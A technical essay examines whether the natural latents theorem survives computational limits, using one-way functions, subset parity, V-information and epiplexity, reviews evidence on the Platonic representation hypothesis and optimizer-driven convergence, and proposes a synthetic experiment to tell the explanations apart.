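The theorem requires Alice and Bob to assign the same probabilities to the observables. Alice gives each pair of strings that can occur a probability of 2⁻¹²⁸. If Bob treats every bit as a fair coin toss, he gives the same pair a probability of 2⁻⁵¹², so the theorem doesn't apply.

However, Bob might know the generator's program. His model could then be that somebody drew a seed and ran the program, which implies exactly Alice's probabilities. He can use this model to produce examples, but he can't calculate the probability of a pair that someone shows him. If the theorem is about the probabilities that a model implies, its premise holds, but he can't use the conclusion. Suppose his latent is X₁, which is always a perfect mediator. The theorem correctly implies that Alice's seed is a function of X₁, but Bob would have to invert the generator to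 compute that function.

Limited computation can even leave a learner without a single predictive distribution. Suppose X₁ is a string of n random bits and X₂ = f(X₁), where f is a *one-way permutation*, a one-way function that gives every n-bit string a different n-bit output. Whichever string the learner predicts first, it is uncertain about n bits. If it starts with X₁, it can then calculate X₂, but if it starts with X₂, it can't then work out X₁. The rules of probability require both orders to give the pair the same probability. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for some strings, an efficient model that fits the forward direction must give the two orders different probabilities, which differ by a factor that exceeds any fixed power of n once n is large enough.

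A similar asymmetry appeared in neural networks trained on rule 30, a simple rule for updating a row of cells that researchers believe is hard to run backwards. The networks predicted the row eight steps later as well as possible, but fell short of the best possible prediction when predicting the earlier row from the later one. Two learners with equal computing power could therefore disagree about the same observables because they saw them in a different order.

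### Estimating, searching and reading

To use a natural latent, a learner that starts with only data needs computation to estimate the distribution, search for the latent and infer its value from an observation.

Estimating the distribution often takes an impractical amount of data. Xu and colleagues point out that one popular estimator of mutual information can't give an estimate above log₂ N bits from a batch of N pairs, so measuring the 128 bits that the generator's strings share would take a batch of 2¹²⁸ pairs. A second estimator has no such limit, but its variance grows exponentially with the mutual information. Another approach is to collect pairs, each from a seed drawn independently at random, until a seed repeats. That would take about 2⁶⁴ pairs, which would fill more than a billion terabytes.

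Searching for an exact natural latent is easy with the full table of probabilities, since labelling the blocks takes roughly one operation per cell. But the table grows exponentially with the number of bits in each observable. With 10 bits each, the table has about a million cells. With 20 bits each it has about a trillion, and with 256 bits each about 10¹⁵⁴, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A short program may describe the whole table, as the generator's does, but the labelling method works on the cells, not the program.

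Reading the latent means applying the function f₁ to an observation. In the earlier bicycle example, the patches display the product of two enormous primes, the smaller of which encodes the colour. Someone who knows the code already knows the distribution and what the latent is, so they don't need to estimate the distribution or search for the latent. Reading the colour from a patch is still infeasible, because it requires factorising the product.

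### A latent that depends on the training method

Other latents are easy to compute but hard to find. Suppose somebody sets 1,000 switches at random every day, and a lamp lights if an odd number of ten particular switches are on. Let X₁ be the positions of the switches and X₂ the state of the lamp. The parity of the ten switches is an exact natural latent of 1 bit. Someone who knows which ten matter can compute it easily from the switches, but a newcomer has to find them among about 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets of ten.

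This is the *subset parity* problem. Identifying the right set takes little data, because each evening rules out about half of the remaining wrong sets. After 100 evenings, the chance that any wrong set still fits is about two in ten million. The search is hard because a partly correct guess matches the lamp no more often than a completely wrong one. The parity of a set with nine right switches and one wrong one matches the lamp exactly half the time, as does the parity of ten wrong ones.

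One learner might treat each evening as an equation and solve for the unknowns by eliminating them one at a time. A little over 1,000 evenings give enough equations, and a laptop can solve them in seconds. Another learner might train a neural network by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small adjustments to reduce the error. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) explain in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that if each adjustment contains a fixed amount of noise, a network of any design needs a number of steps that grows at least as fast as n raised to a multiple of k, where n is the number of switches and k is the number that matter. For ten switches out of 1,000, that is probably too many steps to run.

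Networks can learn small cases. Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network on inputs of up to 30 bits, of which two to four mattered. For each combination of settings, there was a learning rate at which at least a fifth of the runs reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps. The error typically stayed flat for a long time and then fell suddenly. Barak and colleagues show that the networks didn't succeed by chance, since no run finished unusually early and the networks were slowly amplifying the right bits even while the error stayed flat. But the number of steps grew steeply with k, the number of bits that mattered.

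Only the equation-solver therefore finds the parity, even if the network has the same data and far more computation. The network models the lamp as random and independent of the switches. If the lamp sometimes fails, the equation-solver loses this advantage, because a few wrong equations ruin elimination. Researchers believe that every algorithm then needs about as many steps as gradient descent.

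A reader of *The Plan* suggested that if a solution has 1,000 parts that are useless until all of them are in place, a method that improves its model by small steps will need a number of steps exponential in the number of parts. If the solution can grow in chunks that each help a little, the exponent depends only on the size of the largest chunk. The reader hadn't worked this out mathematically, but if it is right, a network should find "dog" much more easily than the parity of ten switches, because fur, barking and four legs each improve its predictions before it has combined them.

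### Measures of information for limited observers

Xu and colleagues propose a measure that takes the observer's limits into account. Let V be the set of predictive models that an observer can use. The V-entropy of Y given X, written H_V(Y|X), is the lowest average of −log₂ P(Y|X) that any model in V achieves. *V-information* is the improvement that X makes possible:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

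V-information equals ordinary mutual information when V contains every possible model. It is never negative, and it is zero when X and Y are independent. Unlike mutual information, it can increase through processing, since a message is more informative to a reader after decryption. It also depends on direction, because predicting a one-way function's output from its input is much easier than the reverse. With a suitably limited V, a moderate number of samples gives a reliable estimate even when the observables are large.

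The result depends on V. If V contains only straight-line predictions with normally distributed errors, V-information is the variance that a linear regression explains. Suppose X is equally likely to be positive or negative, and Y = X². X determines Y completely, but an observer limited to such predictions gets no information about Y from X.

Finzi and colleagues object that V-information limits how long a model may take to run but not the computation needed to find it. Their alternative splits the information in data into two parts. Among programs that run within a time limit T, they choose the one that minimises the length of the program plus the average number of bits needed to encode the data with it. The program's length is the *epiplexity*, which measures the structure an observer with that time limit can use, and the remaining bits are the *time-bounded entropy*. For an efficient observer,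 the output of a pseudorandom generator has time-bounded entropy nearly as large as its number of bits and epiplexity close to a small constant.

The program must be able to produce samples within the time limit as well as calculate probabilities. Without the sampling requirement, a model of a one-way permutation f could give the correct X₁ a probability of 1 by checking that f(X₁) = X₂, even though it could not have found X₁ in that time.

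Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training networks and count the computation used in training. Their formal definition is less strict because it doesn't limit the search for the best program. For the lamp, that program would contain a list of the ten switches, which takes about 78 bits, and would run almost instantly. Under this definition, the structure therefore counts as available to an observer even if the observer could never find the list. Finzi and colleagues mention that this could be remedied by allowing only models that a given training procedure can reach.

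Finzi and colleagues also show that observers with less computing power may need more concepts. In Conway's Game of Life, a simple rule updates a grid of cells, and small patterns called gliders travel across it. An observer with enough computing power can predict the grid 1,000 steps ahead by applying the rule 1,000 times, but one with less has to learn about gliders, including how fast they move and what happens when they collide. Finzi and colleagues haven't proved that this example meets their formal definition of emergence, but they observed the effect with rule 54, a similar rule for a single row of cells. As computation increased, the best networks at first learned more structure. Past a certain point, networks that worked through the intermediate steps did better, and the measured structure dropped sharply, probably because these networks had learned the simple rule.

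In Shannon's terms, the later grid is a function of the earlier one, so the whole later grid is an exact natural latent between them. It is a poor example of an abstraction because it contains every detail. An observer who can't compute the later grid from the earlier one can't use this latent and has a reason to look for gliders instead. Limits on computation can therefore lead to useful abstractions as well as prevent observers from finding them.

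No single measure of unpredictability for computationally limited observers has replaced the others. *Fully Quantum Computational Entropies* (2025) compares two from cryptography. One is high if no computationally limited test can tell a source from a truly unpredictable one, and the other is high if a computationally limited adversary can't guess the source's value. Under standard assumptions, neither is always larger.

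### Which steps of the proof survive

Redundancy is easy to restate for observers with limited computing power. An efficient algorithm must be able to compute the latent from each observable. Mediation can require that, given the latent, X₁ doesn't help an efficient observer predict X₂. An observer with more computing power can compute more latents from each observable, but may also find connections between X₁ and X₂ that a weaker observer missed, which would raise the mediation error. In the generator example, the seed fails the new redundancy condition, and a constant satisfies both new conditions.

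The proof that a mediator determines a redund had four steps. With bounded entropies in place of Shannon's, three of them survive.

1. The uncertainty about Λ′ given Λ still divides into what X₁ would remove and what would remain, because this is how bounded information is defined.
2. Extra knowledge still can't increase uncertainty, as long as the observer is free to ignore it.
3. Shannon information about a pair of variables can be counted in either order. The proof used this to bound what X₁ reveals about Λ′ by the mediation error plus a remainder. Bounded information depends on the order, so this step fails.
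4. The remainder is still at most the redundancy error for X₂, for the same reasons as before.

A one-way permutation f gives a counterexample to the third step. Let X₂ be a string of n random bits, and let X₁ and Alice's latent both be f(X₂). An observer can copy her latent from X₁ or easily compute it from X₂, so it has no redundancy error. Let Bob's latent be a constant, which leaves n bits of uncertainty about hers. The original theorem would require Bob's mediation error to be at least n bits. But inverting f is infeasible, so X₁ gives an efficient observer less than n bits of help in predicting X₂. Finzi and colleagues prove that, as n grows, the shortfall eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of log n. For a strong permutation, it may be nearly all of the n bits.

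Short latents cause fewer problems for this kind of accounting. *Computational Notions of Quantum Min-Entropy* (2017) describes a rule for one bounded measure: revealing a string of ℓ bits lowers the apparent entropy of another variable by at most ℓ bits. The rule fails for long strings. Revealing the 128-bit seed removes all 512 bits of apparent randomness from the generator's output. *Modulus Computational Entropy* (2013) shows that the rule also holds for the standard measure when the string is relatively short. A latent with few possible values, such as an animal's species, should therefore behave more like a latent in Shannon's theory. Such a latent may still be infeasible to read, as the bicycle's colour is when primes encode it.

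Much of the theorem still holds by a different argument. Suppose Bob can use his latent to sample an imaginary X₁ from his model, and then applies Alice's function f₁ to it. If his latent is a perfect mediator, the imaginary X₁ has the same joint distribution with the real X₂ as the real X₁ does. So if Alice's readings of the real X₁ and X₂ disagree with probability δ, Bob's reading of the imaginary X₁ also disagrees with her reading of X₂ with probability δ. The translation is efficient if sampling X₁ and applying f₁ are both efficient.

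The argument also works if mediation holds only for efficient observers, provided that we use a slightly stronger form of it in which no efficient test, even given Bob's latent, can distinguish the real pair from one with an imaginary X₁. Checking whether Alice's two readings agree is an efficient test, so replacing the real X₁ with the imaginary one can't make disagreement noticeably more common. This form of mediation also rules out the counterexample, because checking whether X₁ = f(X₂) is an efficient test too.

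Bob's ability to generate observables is essential. Suppose both observables contain a random string s and unrelated noise, and Bob stores only f(s). His latent determines s and is a perfect mediator in Shannon's sense, but he can't use it to recover s or generate either observable. A learner that needs its latents for prediction would have little use for this latent. But generating observables is often hard in practice. In *The Plan*, Wentworth lists efficient sampling of low-level details from a high-level summary as an unsolved problem.

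### Are important latents cheap to read?

A defender of natural latents can reply that seeds and secret primes are contrived examples, and that the latents people care about are easy to measure. For example, a thermometer measures the temperature of a gas, and averaging a few pixels gives the colour of a bicycle.

A latent that can be read from many noisy observables is more likely to resemble an average than a parity or a cipher. Information usually reaches many places through noisy physical processes, which destroy complicated codes sooner than simple averages. Suppose someone copies 1,000 random bits and gets each one wrong with probability 0.01. The proportion of 1s typically changes by about 0.3 percentage points, but the parity of the copy matches the original parity with probability barely above one half.

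This makes the reply convincing for temperature and much of everyday experience. The reply is weaker where something corrects errors before they build up. Computers do this, so two servers can hold perfect copies of an encrypted file, and cells do it when they copy DNA. A species' genome is one of Wentworth's own examples of a natural latent, and people took most of a century to read one after they identified DNA as its carrier. The main obstacle was a lack of instruments, but the example shows that an important latent can be hard to read.

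The reply also addresses only one of the three computational requirements. A network trained by gradient descent may never find the lamp's parity, even though reading it takes no effort. Wentworth's *The Plan* also lists efficiently finding high-level laws from low-level details as an open problem.

### How much relativity remains

Another reply is that natural latents depend on computing power, but only mildly. The definition could allow all polynomial-time algorithms instead of fixing a particular learner's abilities. Ordinary computers can simulate one another with only a polynomial slowdown, so this class doesn't depend on the machine or programming language. Every practical learner belongs to the class, and a latent that is natural relative to the whole class wouldn't vary between such learners.

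This removes many arbitrary differences, but the class is too broad to describe what particular learners can do. An algorithm whose running time grows as the hundredth power of its input size counts as efficient, although nobody could run it. The class also depends on the physics of the machine. A large quantum computer could factorise the numbers on the bicycle efficiently but, as far as anyone knows, an ordinary computer can't.

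Finzi and colleagues suspect that finer distinctions matter for machine learning, such as whether running time grows as the square or cube of the input's length or as a higher power, and whether a network has a fixed number of layers or can write out intermediate steps. Narrowing the class to the models that one training procedure can reach would describe a real network more accurately and explain why it misses the lamp's parity. But natural latents would then depend on the training procedure, which is part of the learner.

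## World structure and learner bias in trained networks

A training procedure can prevent a network from finding a latent that would be easy to compute. Yet networks with different designs often develop similar internal representations, which Wentworth and Lorell cite as evidence that concepts converge. Their theorem may explain part of the similarity, but so may shared training data, architectural features, objectives (what training rewards) and optimizers (the procedures that adjust the networks' weights).

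### From translatable latents to represented ones

The theorem doesn't imply that a trained network will represent a natural latent. In the example of the box with the low and high dice, a network could predict the second roll equally well by storing which die is on the table or by storing the first roll.

Wentworth and Lorell offer two informal arguments for expecting networks to represent the die. The first is that limited bandwidth favours the smallest mediator. Suppose the network has to pass its information about the first roll through a 1-bit channel. The roll has 1.86 bits of entropy, so it won't fit. The identity of the die does fit, and it preserves all the information the first roll carries about the second.

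The second argument is about robustness. Suppose the network receives both rolls, but a faulty sensor sometimes loses one of them, and the network needs a variable that has the same value whichever roll arrives. Only the die or a constant meets this requirement, and a constant carries no information. A natural latent is the largest redund, so it captures the most information a system can track without relying on any single input.

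Both arguments are plausible, but each depends on an assumption about the learner. A layer of 768 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, can hold 12,288 bits, so a network of that width has no obvious need to discard the details of a die roll. Its training might still favour compact representations, but that preference would come from the training. The robustness argument likewise holds only if inputs are sometimes missing or unreliable.

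The arguments also concern what information a network keeps, whereas most studies of similarity compare how networks arrange it. Wentworth writes in *The Plan* that natural latents reveal much less about how to represent information than about which information to pass around. He would like to train several architectures on several datasets and look for common rules of representation, but he calls this line of work "wide open".

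A similarity score alone can't show whether two networks have learned the same natural latent. Two networks might both store the temperature of a gas, one on an even scale and the other on a scale that stretches the hot end. Each value would determine the other, but a score based on distances would be imperfect. Two networks that stored complete copies of their inputs could get a perfect score, although a complete copy is rarely a natural latent.

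### The Platonic representation hypothesis

The current debate began with *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposed that networks trained with different objectives on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The paper treats a photograph and its caption as two projections of the same underlying events, and proposes that larger models recover more of those events. It suggests several pressures towards convergence, including that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a single task, and that larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation, if one exists.

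The test compares a vision model with a language model using images from Wikipedia and their captions. The standard version has 1,024 pairs. For each pair, the test finds the ten other images that the vision model represents most similarly to the image, and the ten other captions that the language model represents most similarly to the caption. The score is the fraction of those ten images whose captions are among those ten captions, averaged over all pairs.

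Huh and colleagues found that better language models had representations more similar to those of vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on a wide range of tasks also had representations more similar to each other. Huh and colleagues also cite stitching experiments, which join the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a simple trained connection. In 2015, Lenc and Vedaldi stitched a network trained on pictures of objects to one trained on pictures of places, and the combination still worked well. Stitching is closer than a similarity score to the theorem's idea of translation, because it tests whether one network can use another's representations.

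One of their results suggests that training also matters. CLIP models, which learn from images and captions together, agreed with language models more than other vision models did. This agreement fell after further training on image classification.

### What the later tests changed

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that a network's width and depth can inflate its similarity scores. One popular measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares all the pairwise similarities within two sets of representations at once. It gives a positive score even to unrelated random vectors, and the score rises with the number of dimensions. Depth can raise scores because researchers usually report the best match between a layer of one network and a layer of the other, so two networks with 30 layers each offer 900 chances of an accidental match.

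To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched their images, then recalculated the best match between layers. They repeated this many times and counted only the amount by which a real score exceeded the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They concluded that better models increasingly match in which items are neighbours, but not in the distances between them.

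Even the agreement about neighbours may be coarse, since a photograph of a car among 1,024 pictures may have a bus as a neighbour only because the collection contains nothing closer. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) therefore searched for neighbours in much larger collections. With ten neighbours, the agreement score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 in a collection of 1,024 items to 0.008 in one of 15 million. With a single neighbour, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Pairs of models that worked with the same kind of data, however, kept their agreement as the collection grew.

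The agreement between images and text also held steady when the number of neighbours was set at 1 per cent of the collection's size. Koepke and colleagues infer that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange items within each category differently. They also found that the benefit of a stronger language model levelled off for recent models.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the important contrast is between local and global structure or between links and distances. Its local measure was the nearest-neighbour score. Its global measure took the shortest set of links that connects all the items in each model and counted the links that two models shared. After the correction for size, both measures rose with model size, and their correlation across 204 pairs of models was 0.968.

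They then gave each shared link less credit the more its length differed between the two models. The next table shows how much of each score remained as they made this rule stricter. The second column, calculated from their formula, gives the credit for a link whose lengths differ by 10 per cent.

| Strictness setting | Credit for a 10 per cent difference | Local score retained | Global score retained |
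|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Under the stricter rule, the advantage of larger models shrank at both scales. This is more informative than the drop in scores, which any stricter rule would be bound to cause. You et al. conclude that models converge on which items go together much more than on how far apart they are. But they used 1,024 image–text pairs, so their result doesn't resolve the concern that small collections reveal only broad categories.

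Natural latents fit this pattern quite well. Let X₁ be a photograph of a car and X₂ its caption. Both may reveal that the object is a car, but only the photograph shows the angle of the shot, and the year of manufacture may appear only in the caption. A redund over the two can't include the angle or the year, so the theorem gives no reason to expect agreement about either. A failure to agree on such details therefore doesn't count against the theorem.

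The coarse agreement is only weak evidence that the redundancy and mediation conditions make abstractions independent of the learner, because networks could agree about cars for other reasons. None of these scores measures the mediation or redundancy error of a network's internal variables.

### Agreement from human-made data

The critics who object to coarse-graining in physics attribute the similarity between networks to their training data. People chose what to photograph and how to frame it, and they wrote the text. Cameras record roughly the light that human eyes see. Vision and language models therefore learn from two records of the same human-scale world, made by people with the same interests. On this account, a network trained only on simulations of quantum systems might form concepts with no human counterpart.

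A defender can reply that convergence should extend further as the data become more varied. The critics answer that even the most varied data would come from instruments that people designed and pointed. That is true, but it doesn't follow that the readings mainly reflect human habits, since a thermometer designed by people still responds to the temperature of the gas.

Shared data can also help the theorem apply, because the theorem requires two agents to have the same predictive distribution and learning from the same data is one way to get it. The disagreement is about where the regularities in the data come from. Suppose photographers always took pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand. A patch of background would then reveal the animal, and "cow on grass" might well be a natural latent over patches of those photographs. Networks trained on them could agree about this concept, as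 the theorem implies, even though it would partly reflect the photographers' choices.

### How an optimizer can make representations match

Data can't be the whole explanation if many different representations fit the data equally well. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, study a case in which the optimizer chooses between them. Their model is a deep linear network, in which each layer multiplies its input by a matrix:

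f(x) = M_out · W_D ⋯ W₂ · W₁ · M_in · x

Training adjusts the matrices W₁ to W_D. The invertible matrices M_in and M_out stay fixed and stand for the rest of a larger network.

Two such networks learn the same labels from different views of the same data. One receives Z_A·x and the other Z_B·x, where Z_A and Z_B can be any invertible matrices. The labels are a linear function of x plus random noise. Two layers, one from each network, match perfectly if their representations differ only by rotation and rescaling.

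A small example shows why most good solutions don't match. A network receives two numbers, u and v, and must reproduce them. Its first layer multiplies u by a and v by b, and its second layer divides by the same amounts. Any nonzero a and b give the same outputs. But if a = 10 and b = 1, the hidden layer magnifies differences in u tenfold relative to v, so it doesn't match the hidden layer of a network with a = b = 1.

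Stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of training, adjusts the weights after looking at a small random batch of examples. To a first approximation, this has the same effect as adding a penalty to the error that training minimises. The penalty is the learning rate multiplied by the average squared size of the gradient (the slope of the error as the weights change). If u and v are independent and vary equally, and so does the noise in their labels, the penalty in the example is proportional to

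a² + b² + 1/a² + 1/b²

The penalty is 4 when a = b = 1 and about 102 when a = 10 and b = 1, so the optimizer favours equal weight for u and v. If a second network receives 10u in place of u, its penalty is also smallest when its hidden layer gives u and v equal weight. The two hidden layers therefore match up to overall scale, even though the networks' inputs differ.

Ziyin and Chuang prove that the same thing happens in general. Every layer of one network matches every layer of the other, even if the networks differ in depth and width, provided they are wide enough for the task. The proof applies to weights that minimise the error plus the penalty, and it doesn't establish that training always reaches them.

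They list six ways to break the match:

- Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, makes the hidden layer depend on the view of the data. In the example, the second network would give u about 3.2 times the weight of v.
- Gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps and no random batches, preserves differences left over from the starting weights.
- Transforming the labels changes the representation, although transforming the inputs does not.
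- Training may settle at a point that isn't the best solution.
- Each network's data may contain features that the other's lacks.
- The matching solution may be so sharp, in the sense that small changes in the weights greatly increase the error, that training with ordinary step sizes can't stay there.

This mechanism has little to do with the structure of the world, because all the solutions compute the same function of the data. It also doesn't depend on the number of tasks or the capacity of the networks, the pressures that Huh and colleagues emphasise. Natural latents can't explain it either, because the hidden layer determines u and v for any values of a and b, so all these hidden layers are the same latent in terms of entropy. Natural latents might explain why networks contain the same information, while the optimizer explains why they might arrange it in the same way.

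It is unclear how much of this carries over to practical networks, which are nonlinear and usually trained with weight decay. Ziyin and Chuang note that similarity between real models is around 0.2, whereas their theorem gives exactly 1.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

Natural latents are hard to identify in real photographs because nobody has the full table of probabilities. Synthetic data avoid this problem. Suppose an experimenter creates two worlds in which X₁ and X₂ are eight-bit records.

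- In the exact world, four bits are the same in both records, and the other four in each record are private coin tosses. The four copied bits are an exact natural latent.
- In the noisy world, every bit of X₂ is a copy of the corresponding bit of X₁, but each copy is wrong with probability 0.11.

In both worlds, each record on its own looks like eight coin tosses, and the two records share 4 bits of information. A standard inequality for noisy bits implies that any latent in the noisy world has a mediation or redundancy error of at least 0.49 bits. If the experimenter declares a tolerance of 0.1 bits before training, the exact world therefore has a natural latent and the noisy world has none. The experimenter must also decide in advance how to split the 16 bits into two records, because regrouping them afterwards could create or remove a natural latent.

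In each pair of networks, one reads X₁ and predicts X₂, while the other reads X₂ and predicts X₁, much as vision and language models receive different data about the same events. Each network must pass its information through a 4-bit channel, which allows 16 codes. Some pairs come from the same family, with the same architecture and optimizer, while others mix families. A fixed scrambling of each record can hide which bits are which, but it should be easy to undo, because otherwise the task might become as hard to learn as subset parity.

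There are at most 65,536 possible pairs of records, so the experimenter can go through them all and calculate exactly each code's mediation and redundancy errors and the uncertainty about one network's code given the other's. If each network in the noisy world keeps four whole bits, this uncertainty is 2 bits when both keep the same four positions, 4 bits when they share none, and 3 bits on average when they choose positions at random.

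The next table shows what each explanation, in its strongest form, predicts for that uncertainty if all the networks learn from the same examples.

| World and learners | Natural latents with limited bandwidth | Shared data | Learner bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact world, same family | 0 bits | 0 bits | Low |
| Exact world, different families | 0 bits | 0 bits | Higher |
| Noisy world, same family | About 3 bits | About 2 bits | About 2 bits |
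| Noisy world, different families | About 3 bits | About 2 bits | About 3 bits |

If natural latents cause the agreement, it should depend only on the world. In the noisy world, there are 70 ways to keep four of the eight bits, and all predict the other record equally well, so nothing favours a common choice. Finding that different families keep private bits in the exact world, despite the narrow channel, would count against this explanation. So would finding that they agree in the noisy world as closely as the noise allows, because something else would then be producing the agreement.

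If shared data are enough to determine the choice, networks trained on the same examples should make the same choice in every cell. An uncertainty of 3 bits in the noisy world would be evidence against this. If the learner's biases are responsible, networks from the same family should agree more than networks from different families. Equal agreement within and between families would be evidence against that explanation, at least for the families tested.

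The exact world is the easier test for natural latents. Any code that predicts as well as possible there must keep exactly the four copied bits, so it only remains to see whether ordinary training finds them. The experimenter can then widen the channel to 256 codes, enough for all eight bits. If the code still leaves out the private bits, limited bandwidth can't be the reason, and the cause is more likely to be the objective or the optimizer.

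Turning weight decay on and off would test the optimizer's influence separately. If the result for linear networks carries over, weight decay should lower the similarity scores of the layers before the channel without changing the information in the codes. If the scores didn't change, the mechanism in Ziyin and Chuang would probably not explain why these networks are alike.

A further variation addresses the claim about human-made data. Suppose every archive copies the same three bits, plus a fourth that depends on the collector, such as bit 4 in one archive and bit 5 in another. Networks trained on the same archive should agree about all four bits, while networks trained on different archives should leave 1 bit of uncertainty about each other's codes. The critics predict the same result that the theorem implies, because the collector's bit is part of that archive's natural latent. The result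 would count against the critics only if the networks left the collector's bit out.

Such an experiment could show that networks pick up a collector's habits from the data, but it couldn't measure how much of the similarity between real vision and language models comes from human habits. To measure that, someone might train one network on photographs that people chose to take and another on footage from cameras left running in randomly chosen places, then test whether the two networks are still similar.
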